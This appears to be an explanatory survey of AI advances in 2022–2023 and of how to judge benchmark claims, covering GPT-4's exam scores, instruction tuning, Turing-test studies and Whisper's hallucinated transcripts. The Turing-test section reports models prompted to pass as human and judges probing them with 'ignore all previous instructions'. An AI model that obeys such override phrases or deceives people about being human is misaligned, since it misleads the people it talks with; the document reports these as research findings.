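# AI capability advances of 2022 and 2023 in language, speech, games, robotics and science, and how to judge them

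## What advanced in 2022 and 2023, and six questions to ask of each claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation, recognising a face or planning a chess move. Many of its subfields advanced in 2022 and 2023. Developers reported programs that solved contest problems in code, turned a sentence into a picture or a song, and transcribed speech nearly as well as professionals. Other programs beat expert players at a game of bluff, outflew champion drone pilots, or forecast the weather ten days ahead with less error than the leading physics simulation. The public encountered these advances mostly through ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It had 100 million monthly users a few months later.

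Most of the dates below come from two yearly surveys by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) has a timeline of 2022, and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) has one of 2023. Three Google executives, Dean, Hassabis and Manyika (2023), reviewed their own company's year in *2023*. AI Impacts, a research group, keeps a list of notable capabilities that adds some games and a drone.

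| Date | System | Field | What it did | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 | AlphaCode | Programming | Wrote contest programs at about the median entrant's level | DeepMind |
| Feb 2022 | Tokamak controller | Fusion | Learned to control the hot plasma in a reactor | DeepMind |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | Language | Handled text, translation and code in one very large model | Google |
| Apr 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Images | Made pictures from written descriptions | OpenAI |
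| May 2022 | Gato | Many at once | Played games, captioned images, chatted and moved a robot arm | DeepMind |
| Jul 2022 | No Language Left Behind | Translation | Translated across 200 languages | Meta |
| Aug 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Images | Made pictures from text, with the model free to download | Stability AI |
| Sep 2022 | Whisper | Speech | Transcribed recordings | OpenAI |
| Oct 2022 | AlphaTensor | Algorithms | Found faster ways to multiply matrices | DeepMind |
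| Nov 2022 | Cicero | Games | Negotiated and played Diplomacy with people | Meta |
| Nov 2022 | ChatGPT | Conversation | Answered questions and wrote essays in dialogue | OpenAI |
| 2022 | DeepNash | Games | Won most of its Stratego games against experts | DeepMind |
| 2022 | Swift | Robotics | Won drone races against three world champions | University of Zurich |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | Language | Scored at human level on several professional exams | OpenAI |
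| May 2023 | MusicLM | Music | Made music from text or humming | Google |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini | Language, images, sound | Took in text, pictures, audio and video | Google |
| Dec 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | Programming | Outscored most contest entrants | Google DeepMind |
| 2023 | DreamerV3 | Games | Collected diamonds in Minecraft without human examples | DeepMind, University of Toronto |
| 2023 | AlphaDev | Algorithms | Found faster sorting routines | Google DeepMind |
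| 2023 | RT-2 | Robotics | Turned camera images and instructions into robot actions | Google DeepMind |
| 2023 | GraphCast | Weather | Forecast global weather up to ten days ahead | Google DeepMind |
| 2023 | AlphaMissense | Biology | Sorted genetic variants into likely harmful and likely benign | Google DeepMind |

Lists like these leave out what laboratories tried without success in the same two years, so they cannot show how often the methods work. Fourteen of the 22 systems came from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, a share that would be lower in a list that relied less on Google's own review.

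People also draw two different conclusions from a list of advances like this one: that the same methods work in many fields, and that a single system has become good at many things. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote with the backing of 30 nations, defines a "general-purpose" system as one that can perform, or adapt to, a wide variety of tasks, and a "narrow" system as one that does a single task or a few very similar ones. GraphCast is narrow because it only forecasts weather, while GPT-4 is general-purpose and can write verse, code and exam answers. A long list of narrow successes is some evidence for the first conclusion but none for the second.

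### How the systems learn

Nearly every system in the table is built around a neural network, a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The weights start out random. During training, a program compares the network's output on each example with the output the developers want, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions or billions of examples, the weights hold useful patterns. In a network for images, for example, early layers come to respond to edges and later ones to faces or whole objects.

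Models usually take in data as a sequence of tokens. A token is one unit of the sequence a model takes in or produces, such as a piece of a word, a patch of an image, a slice of sound or a robot action. Tokens are a large part of why one design could spread so far, because a network built for text can also process a picture or an arm movement once developers have cut it into tokens. A language model such as PaLM is trained only to predict the next token from the ones before it. Dean (2023), in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, points out that models trained this way on enough varied text could translate, write code and answer questions, though nobody had trained them specifically for those jobs.

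The usual network design for this is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. For each token, a transformer computes how relevant every other token in the sequence is, and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. In "the pilot thanked the engineer because she had fixed the rotor", it can use "engineer", two words back, when processing "she". Because every token is compared with every other, a sequence twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Dean and colleagues list vision, audio, genomics and protein folding among the fields that have since adopted the design.

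Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns broad background knowledge from a large general dataset, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as answering medical questions or conversing politely.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial instead of by example. The system acts, a rule or a person scores the outcome, and the actions that led to higher reward become more likely. Chatbot developers use it after pretraining, with people's preferences as the reward. In games, the system can play against copies of itself, which researchers call self-play. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program of 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go this way without seeing a human game. Reinforcement learning has since become more important for language models too. The *International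 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits much of the recent progress to models that generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which developers train partly by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and code that a program can check.

### How researchers test them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of labelled photographs, and the score is the share that a system labels correctly. A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on the same tasks under stated conditions. Once the best systems come close to the maximum score, a benchmark is no longer useful for telling them apart. Stanford HAI dropped more than a dozen benchmarks, including ImageNet, from its 2024 survey, mostly because scores had stopped improving.

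Reported weaknesses also go out of date. The same survey listed competition-level mathematics among the tasks at which AI still trailed people at the end of 2023. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a gold-medal score.

The meaning of a test score depends heavily on how the test relates to the training data. For a speech recogniser trained on audiobooks, new audiobook recordings are in-distribution, meaning that they are the same kind of data, while a crackling phone call is out-of-distribution. Scores are usually lower on out-of-distribution data. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the training data, because the system may then be repeating memorised text.

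### Where the fields stood at the end of 2021

AI already matched or beat people on many short tests with one right answer. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* lists a best score of 91.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, compared with 89.8 for people. The best transcription system got about 1.4 words in a hundred wrong on clean audiobook recordings. AI did worse on reasoning, with the top system correctly answering 69% of the harder logic questions from the American law-school entrance exam. Before Google's Minerva model of 2022, the best published score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, was 6.9%, according to Dean.

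At the start of 2022, the standard programming benchmark, HumanEval, was only a few months old, and the coding assistant Copilot did not go on sale to individual developers until that June. Image generators were most convincing when limited to one category, especially human faces. Listeners had rated synthetic voices almost as highly as professional recordings as early as 2017.

AI had advanced furthest in games. Chess engines had overtaken the best human players long before, and by 2020 programs had beaten professionals or top-ranked players at Go, shogi, six-player poker and the video games StarCraft and Dota 2. Programs had not yet mastered games in which players must persuade each other. They also lacked versatility, as even AlphaZero, which used one algorithm, needed a separate training run for each game.

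Before 2022, robots had achieved isolated feats, such as a mechanical hand solving a Rubik's cube in 2019. In biology, later work built on the breakthrough of AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021 and which predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins with great accuracy. AI had advanced less in other sciences. Weather services relied on simulating the physics of the atmosphere, engineers designed the controllers for fusion plasma by hand, and one of the records that AlphaTensor later broke, for multiplying small matrices in a finite number system, had stood for some fifty years.

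### Six questions

A headline score leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in almost all of them. Their concern was construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability it is meant to measure. Pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the review's percentages are best treated as rough. The concern applies equally to games, robots and weather forecasts, and it can be divided into six questions.

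*What exactly was the task, and what was the system given?* Words such as "reasoning" can describe very different tasks. The benchmark GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It gives a system word problems from school arithmetic, and a program checks whether the final answer is correct. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The system's inputs and limits matter as much as the task. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, saw the game through a camera view and had a cap on its clicking speed. Without those limits, a win could have shown only that a computer can click faster than a person.

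*Which people or earlier systems did the testers compare it with?* "Human level" may refer to champions, hobbyists or hurried paid volunteers. Stanford HAI describes Cicero as playing in the top 10% of human participants. AI Impacts specifies that those participants were people who had played more than one game on a particular website. Only about a third of the benchmarks in the review had any human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so small margins are suspect. Stanford HAI's 2022 report put the best system one point below people on a test of questions about images, at 79.8 against 80.8, but its 2024 report gives 2020 as the year AI surpassed people on that kind of task.

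*Had the system trained on the same kind of data as the test?* A system can score well on data like its training data and still fail on data that is slightly different. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success there does not predict success with larger numbers. Contamination, in which test material appears in the training data, is harder to rule out because most developers do not track or disclose it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 38% reused material from older benchmarks or human exams, and much of that material is probably online, where it could have entered training data.

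*Who measured it, and has anyone repeated the result?* A company that tests its own product chooses the benchmarks, the wording of the prompts and the rivals. The claim that Google's largest Gemini model beat the previous best on 30 of 32 benchmarks comes from Google's own technical report. It may be true, but it should count for less than a result from outsiders, such as the Stanford researchers who launched HELM in November 2022 to run many companies' models through the same tests. This question matters more in some fields than in others. Anyone with some algebra can check that a new way of multiplying matrices gives the right answer, but outsiders can't check a claim about a chatbot without access to the model.

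*Does it hold when conditions change or an opponent looks for weaknesses?* An average over ordinary cases hides the rare failures that an adversary looks for. In 2022, years after Go programs had surpassed the human champions, researchers used machine learning to find strategies that people could use to beat the best programs. Performance can also fall without an adversary. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence to a mathematics problem can markedly reduce language models' accuracy.

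*Does it carry over to other tasks and to use outside the test?* Transfer means that training on one task improves performance on another, and it distinguishes a versatile system from a collection of separate skills. Usefulness outside the test is a separate question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. In one study it cites, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly on complex tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them faster.

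## Conversation and written exams

ChatGPT got its knowledge from pretraining and its ability to hold a conversation from a much smaller amount of fine-tuning. OpenAI had largely worked out the pretraining by 2020 with GPT-3, but that model was awkward to use.

### From predicting text to answering people

A pretrained language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The output is fluent, but the model is continuing a text rather than replying to someone. After "What is the capital of Peru?", GPT-3 might produce "Lima" or four more quiz questions, because web pages contain both kinds of continuation. Users worked around this with few-shot prompting, writing a few sample questions and answers above the real question to make an answer the most likely continuation.

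*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that responds to requests directly. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, took most of the prompts from customers who had been trying earlier versions, and trained the model in three steps.

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with good answers that contractors had written. The model still learned to predict the next token, but now from text in which an answer always followed a request.

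The second step was to build an automatic judge. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. From rankings on 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained another network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. They fitted the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts which one a contractor would prefer:

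P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. When the reward model gave a low probability to the answer a contractor had chosen, training adjusted the model's weights to raise that probability.

The last step was reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts, with the reward model's score as the reward. The reward model only approximates the contractors' taste, however, and a model that trains against it for long enough can drift towards odd text that scores well and that nobody would like. The researchers therefore rewarded each answer with

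r(answer) − β log(p_new(answer) / p_old(answer))

Here p_old is the probability that the model from the first step gives to the answer, p_new is its probability under the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become far more likely needs a correspondingly higher score to offset the penalty. The researchers also mixed in some pretraining text, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse on several reading and translation benchmarks.

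Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should only use information from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

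OpenAI was testing its own product, with judges it had hired and trained. But a separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a preference rate of 85% is high. The result shows that people liked the answers better, but it doesn't show that the model knew more.

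OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for GPT-4, the successor to these models, on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before its training on human preferences and 74.0% after it. Nearly all the knowledge was there after pretraining, and the later training made it easy for ordinary people to use.

ChatGPT did the same for a much larger public. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) describes it as a public chatbot version of GPT-3.5, a family of models that OpenAI had developed from GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The paper also mentions reports of more than a million sign-ups within six days. ChatGPT was a modest technical advance, since OpenAI had published the InstructGPT method eight months earlier.

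### Writing out the reasoning

Researchers also found in 2022 that they could improve a model's answers without further training. In chain-of-thought prompting, the sample answers in the prompt include worked steps, and the model then writes its own steps before answering. This probably helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that must answer at once has only one pass through its layers to find the answer, while writing down intermediate results gives it more passes and lets it use those results as input. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, who introduced the method, reported that it raised PaLM's score on the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K from 18% to 57%.

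The effect extends beyond arithmetic. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, gave GPT-4 the same multiple-choice law questions under two prompts. One contained only the instruction "Please answer the following question", while the other included formatting instructions and several sample questions with reasoned answers. GPT-4 answered 70.9% correctly with the first prompt and 79.5% with the second. Changing the prompt raised the score by almost nine points, though the prompts differed in several ways, so the gain can't be attributed to written-out reasoning alone.

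Some comparisons between models therefore mix the effect of the model with the effect of the prompting. OpenAI reported scores on GSM8K of 92.0% for GPT-4 and 57.1% for GPT-3.5, but its table lists chain-of-thought prompting only for GPT-4. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included part of the benchmark's training questions, and it advised readers to treat the score as falling between that of a model with no training on the benchmark and that of a model tuned specifically for it.

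### GPT-4's exam results

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it led with the model's scores on exams written for people. The scores were uneven, as this selection shows. The percentile in brackets is the share of human candidates who scored lower. AP exams are university-level papers for American school pupils.

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law licence) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) | 213 (about 10th) |
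| LSAT (law-school entrance) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) | 43 (31st–33rd) |
| GRE verbal (graduate-school entrance) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 (about 63rd) |
| GRE writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) | 1 of 5 (0–7th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
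| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) |

GPT-4 scored much higher than its predecessor on exams that reward wide reading, but no higher on the two essay-heavy exams in the table. It scored slightly lower on the mathematics contest, and its rating in programming contests was below the 5th percentile.

OpenAI used recent past papers where it could and otherwise bought practice papers from 2022 and 2023. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt contained sample questions with model explanations, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation before its letter, so these scores include the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. The testers settled their method on one paper, then ran a second, held-back paper once for the final score. One or two paid graders with relevant experience marked the formal essays, and GPT-4 wrote each essay only once. The design is reasonable,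 but its weak point is the percentiles, which depend on who else sat the exam.

### Choosing whom to compare with on the bar exam

Most American states use the Uniform Bar Exam to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks, and the most common pass mark is 270. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice half. With the best prompts and settings they tried, it got 50.3% right, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the average student. They predicted that a language model would pass that half in the near future. A few months later, they were among the outside collaborators who gave GPT-4 the whole exam for OpenAI. Tech Brew (2024) notes that a separate paper reported a score of 297, one point below OpenAI's figure and still enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses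 the exam.

OpenAI described this as a score in the top 10% of test takers, and newspapers repeated it widely. Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to find out where the percentile came from. The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its own. The closest match he found was an unofficial conversion from the February 2019 sitting of the Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than July candidates. He recalculated GPT-4's position against other groups:

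| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart, but nobody publishes the distribution for first-timers, so Martínez had to estimate it. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve centred on 287.6, which is double the official first-timer average of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, because examiners scale the two halves alike. He then gave the curve the one width that matches New York's pass rate. On that curve, about 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4's 298 and about 31% score below 270. Of every 100 first-timers, 69 pass, and 31 of those 69 score lower than GPT-4, which puts it at the 45th percentile of those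 who passed. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, but his results give the 45th, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) also gives the 45th when citing him.

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez favours comparing GPT-4 with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the aim is to compare it with an actual lawyer. The comparison with people who passed is harsher than it looks, because anyone who barely passes with 270 is at the bottom of that group by definition, and candidates have little reason to aim much higher than a pass. For a claim about "test takers", the first-time and July figures seem the fairest, and they put GPT-4 somewhere in the 60s by percentile.

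The essay marks are less certain than the rest. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost the same as the 75.7% in the collaborators' paper. Some of those collaborators marked the essays themselves. They were lawyers but not trained bar examiners, and they used no official marking scheme. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. Independent lawyers later marked blinded samples and gave equal or higher scores, though also without the official scheme. If the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-timers on the essays to the 24th.

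None of this changes the conclusion that GPT-4 passed, because it scored 28 points above the pass mark. It also still did much better than GPT-3.5, rising from about the 2nd percentile among first-time test-takers to the 62nd. As Martínez points out, the exam may still overstate any language model's legal skill. A model trained on a vast amount of text is in effect taking a closed-book exam with the books open, and practising lawyers spend little of their time on multiple-choice questions.

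### How OpenAI looked for leaked questions

To check the exams for contamination, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from every exam question and from the pretraining data, then took three random 50-character strings from each question. If any of the three appeared in the pretraining data, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

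The check flagged no questions on the bar exam, 39% on the LSAT, 73% on AP US History and all of the GRE writing tasks. GPT-4 did not always do better on flagged questions. On the LSAT, it got 64% of them right and 84% of the others, so removing the flagged ones would have raised its score from 163 to 169. On AP English Literature, it got 76% of the flagged multiple-choice questions right and 60% of the others, but only ten questions were unflagged.

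The check mainly catches copied text. It can miss a question that has been paraphrased, translated or retyped with small changes, or a forum discussion that explains the answer without quoting the question. It can also flag questions wrongly, because it compares only the question and ignores the answer. When it flags every question, as in GRE writing, none are left to calculate a clean score from. OpenAI did not check the data from the later preference training, though it thought that dataset too small to matter much. Outsiders cannot repeat the check because OpenAI has not disclosed how it put together its training data. Contamination is somewhat less likely for the bar exam result. For their earlier test of GPT-3.5, Bommarito and Katz had chosen a practice paper that the examiners sell, because a model was unlikely to have learned from it.

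### Can people tell it from a person?

Exam results are weak evidence of how well a model converses. The best-known test of conversation is the one the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Two controlled experiments have since run this test on large language models.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used a simplified Turing test with one conversation at a time. They recruited 500 people online. A fifth of them played the human witness, and the rest each questioned one witness for five minutes and then judged whether it was a person or a machine. The witness was a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. A long prompt told both GPT models to act like a young person who uses slang, makes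 spelling mistakes and isn't taking the game very seriously. The chat software also delayed their replies so that typing speed would not give them away.

Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50% and ELIZA 22%. GPT-4 passed by the rule the researchers had set in advance, because its rate was not significantly below 50% while ELIZA's was. But judges as a group recognised real people as human 67% of the time, significantly more often than they took GPT-4 for a human. The paper's title therefore claims a little too much, although an individual judge couldn't reliably spot GPT-4.

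The later experiment was closer to Turing's design and harder for the machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the judge chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes and had to pick the human. The 284 participants, 126 of them psychology students and the rest online workers, played 1,023 games that counted. An AI that imitated a person perfectly would be picked as the human in half of them.

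| AI witness | Told to play a character? | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

The instructions mattered about as much as the model. GPT-4.5 won twice as often when it was told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture as it did without a character. The researchers had chosen this character after trying five prompts on seven models. They did not test GPT-4o with it, so GPT-4o's low score may owe more to the missing prompt than to the model. A win rate of 73% is also strange for a test of imitation, because it means that GPT-4.5 matched the judges' idea of how a human chats better than the actual humans did.

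The games were short, with a median of eight messages, and in 61% of them the judge made small talk. Only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre to see the reaction, or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did this. So the experiment is good evidence that a well-prompted model can pass for a human stranger in a brief, casual chat. It is much weaker evidence about long conversations or trained judges, and hardly any evidence about intelligence, which the judges mostly didn't test.

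### Harder exams and persistent errors

GPT-4's exam scores are now out of date, and so are many of the tests. In 2023 it got 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 school and professional subjects, which left little room for later models to improve. Researchers responded with harder questions. GPQA, from late 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the relevant field got 65% of them right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with half an hour per question and full use of the web. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, has about 2,500 questions from specialists in over a hundred subjects. The best models at the time got fewer than one in ten right.

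Neither lead lasted long. In February 2026 Google reported that its Gemini 3.1 Pro model scored about 94% on GPQA's most carefully checked subset and about 44% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools such as web search. These are Google's own figures, and later models have probably passed them. GPQA scores no longer separate the leading systems, but scores on Humanity's Last Exam still had room to rise then.

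Language models have improved more slowly at avoiding false statements than at answering hard questions. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the then-current GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own factual tests, but the company warned that it still invented facts and could be confidently wrong. GPT-4's confidence in a multiple-choice answer was initially a good guide to how often such answers were right, but preference training made it much less reliable.

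Exam marking may be part of the cause. Most exams give zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, so a model that guesses will outscore one that leaves blanks when it is unsure. In September 2025 OpenAI published a comparison on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model ranks slightly higher on correct answers alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

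## Speech, music and images

Researchers agreed on how to score speech recognition long before 2022, so its progress is easier to judge than that of conversation. The usual score is the word error rate. A tester lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript and counts the words that the system got wrong (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). If the reference has N words,

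word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a speaker says "the pilot asked the tower for permission to land early" and the system writes "the pilot asked the power for permission to land", the system has made one substitution ("power" for "tower") and one deletion ("early"). The speaker said ten words, so the word error rate is 2/10, or 20%. Added words also count as errors, so a system that adds many words can have an error rate above 100%.

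The formula gives every word the same weight, so losing "not" from a doctor's notes counts the same as losing "the". It also counts harmless differences as errors, such as "you're" for "you are". To limit this, testers first run both transcripts through a normaliser, a program that strips punctuation and standardises spelling and numbers.

### Whisper

OpenAI released its speech recogniser Whisper in September 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, explain that they chose a standard transformer so that a new network design would not confuse the results. The training data was unusual, consisting of 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English text.

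Many online transcripts were produced by older speech recognition systems, and a model trained on them would learn their mistakes. The researchers wrote filters to remove transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those written all in capitals or without any commas. Some bad data still got through. Most of the supposed Welsh translation data was English audio with English captions, which a language detector had mislabelled.

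Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound at a time. A program first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong the sound is in each of 80 frequency bands every hundredth of a second. One half of the transformer reads the grid, and the other half writes text one token at a time, much as a language model does, but guided by the sound. The first token it predicts identifies the language. The next specifies whether to transcribe the speech or translate it into English, and then the text begins.

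Whisper does three jobs with a single set of weights, though not equally well. It set a record for translating speech into English on one standard benchmark. On a test of identifying 102 languages, it got only 64.5% of clips right, compared with 77.7% for the best earlier system. Its training data had nothing in 20 of those languages.

To test transcription, Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a model trained very differently. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, describe how wav2vec 2.0 pretrains on speech without transcripts. Parts of the recording are hidden, and the network has to pick the right sound for each gap from among decoys. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller amount of transcribed speech. The version in this comparison had trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Whisper had not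 used the training data from any of the test datasets, so its scores are zero-shot.

| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean audiobooks | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| LibriSpeech, harder audiobooks | 6.2% | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% | 61.9% |
| Common Voice, sentences read by volunteers | 29.9% | 9.0% | 69.9% |
| CallHome, phone calls | 34.8% | 17.6% | 49.4% |
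| CORAAL, interviews in African American English | 35.6% | 16.2% | 54.5% |
| CHiME6, dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% | 61.2% |
| Average of all 13 datasets except clean LibriSpeech | 29.3% | 12.8% | 55.2% |

The two models tie on clean audiobooks, but wav2vec 2.0 makes more than twice as many errors on average elsewhere, so the first row alone would make them look equally good.

The researchers calculated the last figure in the table, 55.2%, by averaging the percentage reductions for the 13 datasets. Comparing the average error rates instead, which fall from 29.3 to 12.8, gives a reduction of 16.5/29.3, or 56.3%. The two methods can differ by much more. For the dinner parties and the harder audiobooks alone, the first gives about 39% and the second 57%. The first method weights every dataset equally, while the second gives more weight to those with higher error rates. Both are legitimate,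 and here they agree closely.

### What "human parity" had compared

The 2015 paper "Deep Speech 2" reported that its speech recogniser matched people on clean LibriSpeech recordings, where the measured human error rate was 5.8%. The best machine error rate in 2021 was 1.4%, about a quarter of the human rate, but models trained on LibriSpeech still made roughly twice as many errors as a person on other recordings.

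Radford and colleagues argue that claims of "human parity" on LibriSpeech had compared two different abilities. People who transcribe LibriSpeech for a human baseline have had little or no practice on it, so their score measures how well they handle unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, material. The machines had trained on many hours of the same kind of audiobook, so their score measured in-distribution performance.

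The argument is convincing, and it applies to many human baselines outside speech. Whisper's zero-shot scores are fairer to compare with a person's, though its 680,000 hours of training audio from the web probably included plenty of speech that resembled the tests. The researchers removed overlapping transcripts only for the test datasets they thought most at risk of overlap, such as the TED talks.

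"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" compared Whisper with professional transcribers on 25 recordings that included broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. Four services that used only people were a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper. A fifth, whose transcribers had help from a computer, was 1.15 percentage points more accurate. With so few recordings, the result supports little more than the claim that Whisper is close to professional accuracy in English.

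OpenAI was again testing its own product, using a normaliser it had developed alongside Whisper. When the researchers tried an independent normaliser, most results barely changed, but OpenAI's version had favoured Whisper on three datasets. Outsiders could check the results, unlike those for GPT-4, because OpenAI published Whisper's weights.

Accuracy in other languages depended heavily on the amount of training data. Across languages, the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in transcribed hours. Most languages had less than 1,000 hours, and reaching 16,000 may be impossible for a small language.

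### Invented passages

Whisper sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. Radford and colleagues listed this among its faults in 2022, along with a tendency to get stuck repeating itself. The half of Whisper that writes text is in effect a language model, so it can produce a fluent sentence even when the audio contains little information.

In the best-known study of the problem, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or falsely implied authority. That is roughly 130 transcripts with invented text, about 50 of which contained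 something harmful. Whisper invented text more often for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do.

A rate of one per cent is low for casual notes but high for medical records. The problem barely shows in an average word error rate, because five invented words in a thousand-word interview add only half a percentage point.

*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports that Whisper invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman was talking about her mother's death and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much." Another transcript ended with "Subtitles by", which Whisper very likely learned from captions in its training data.

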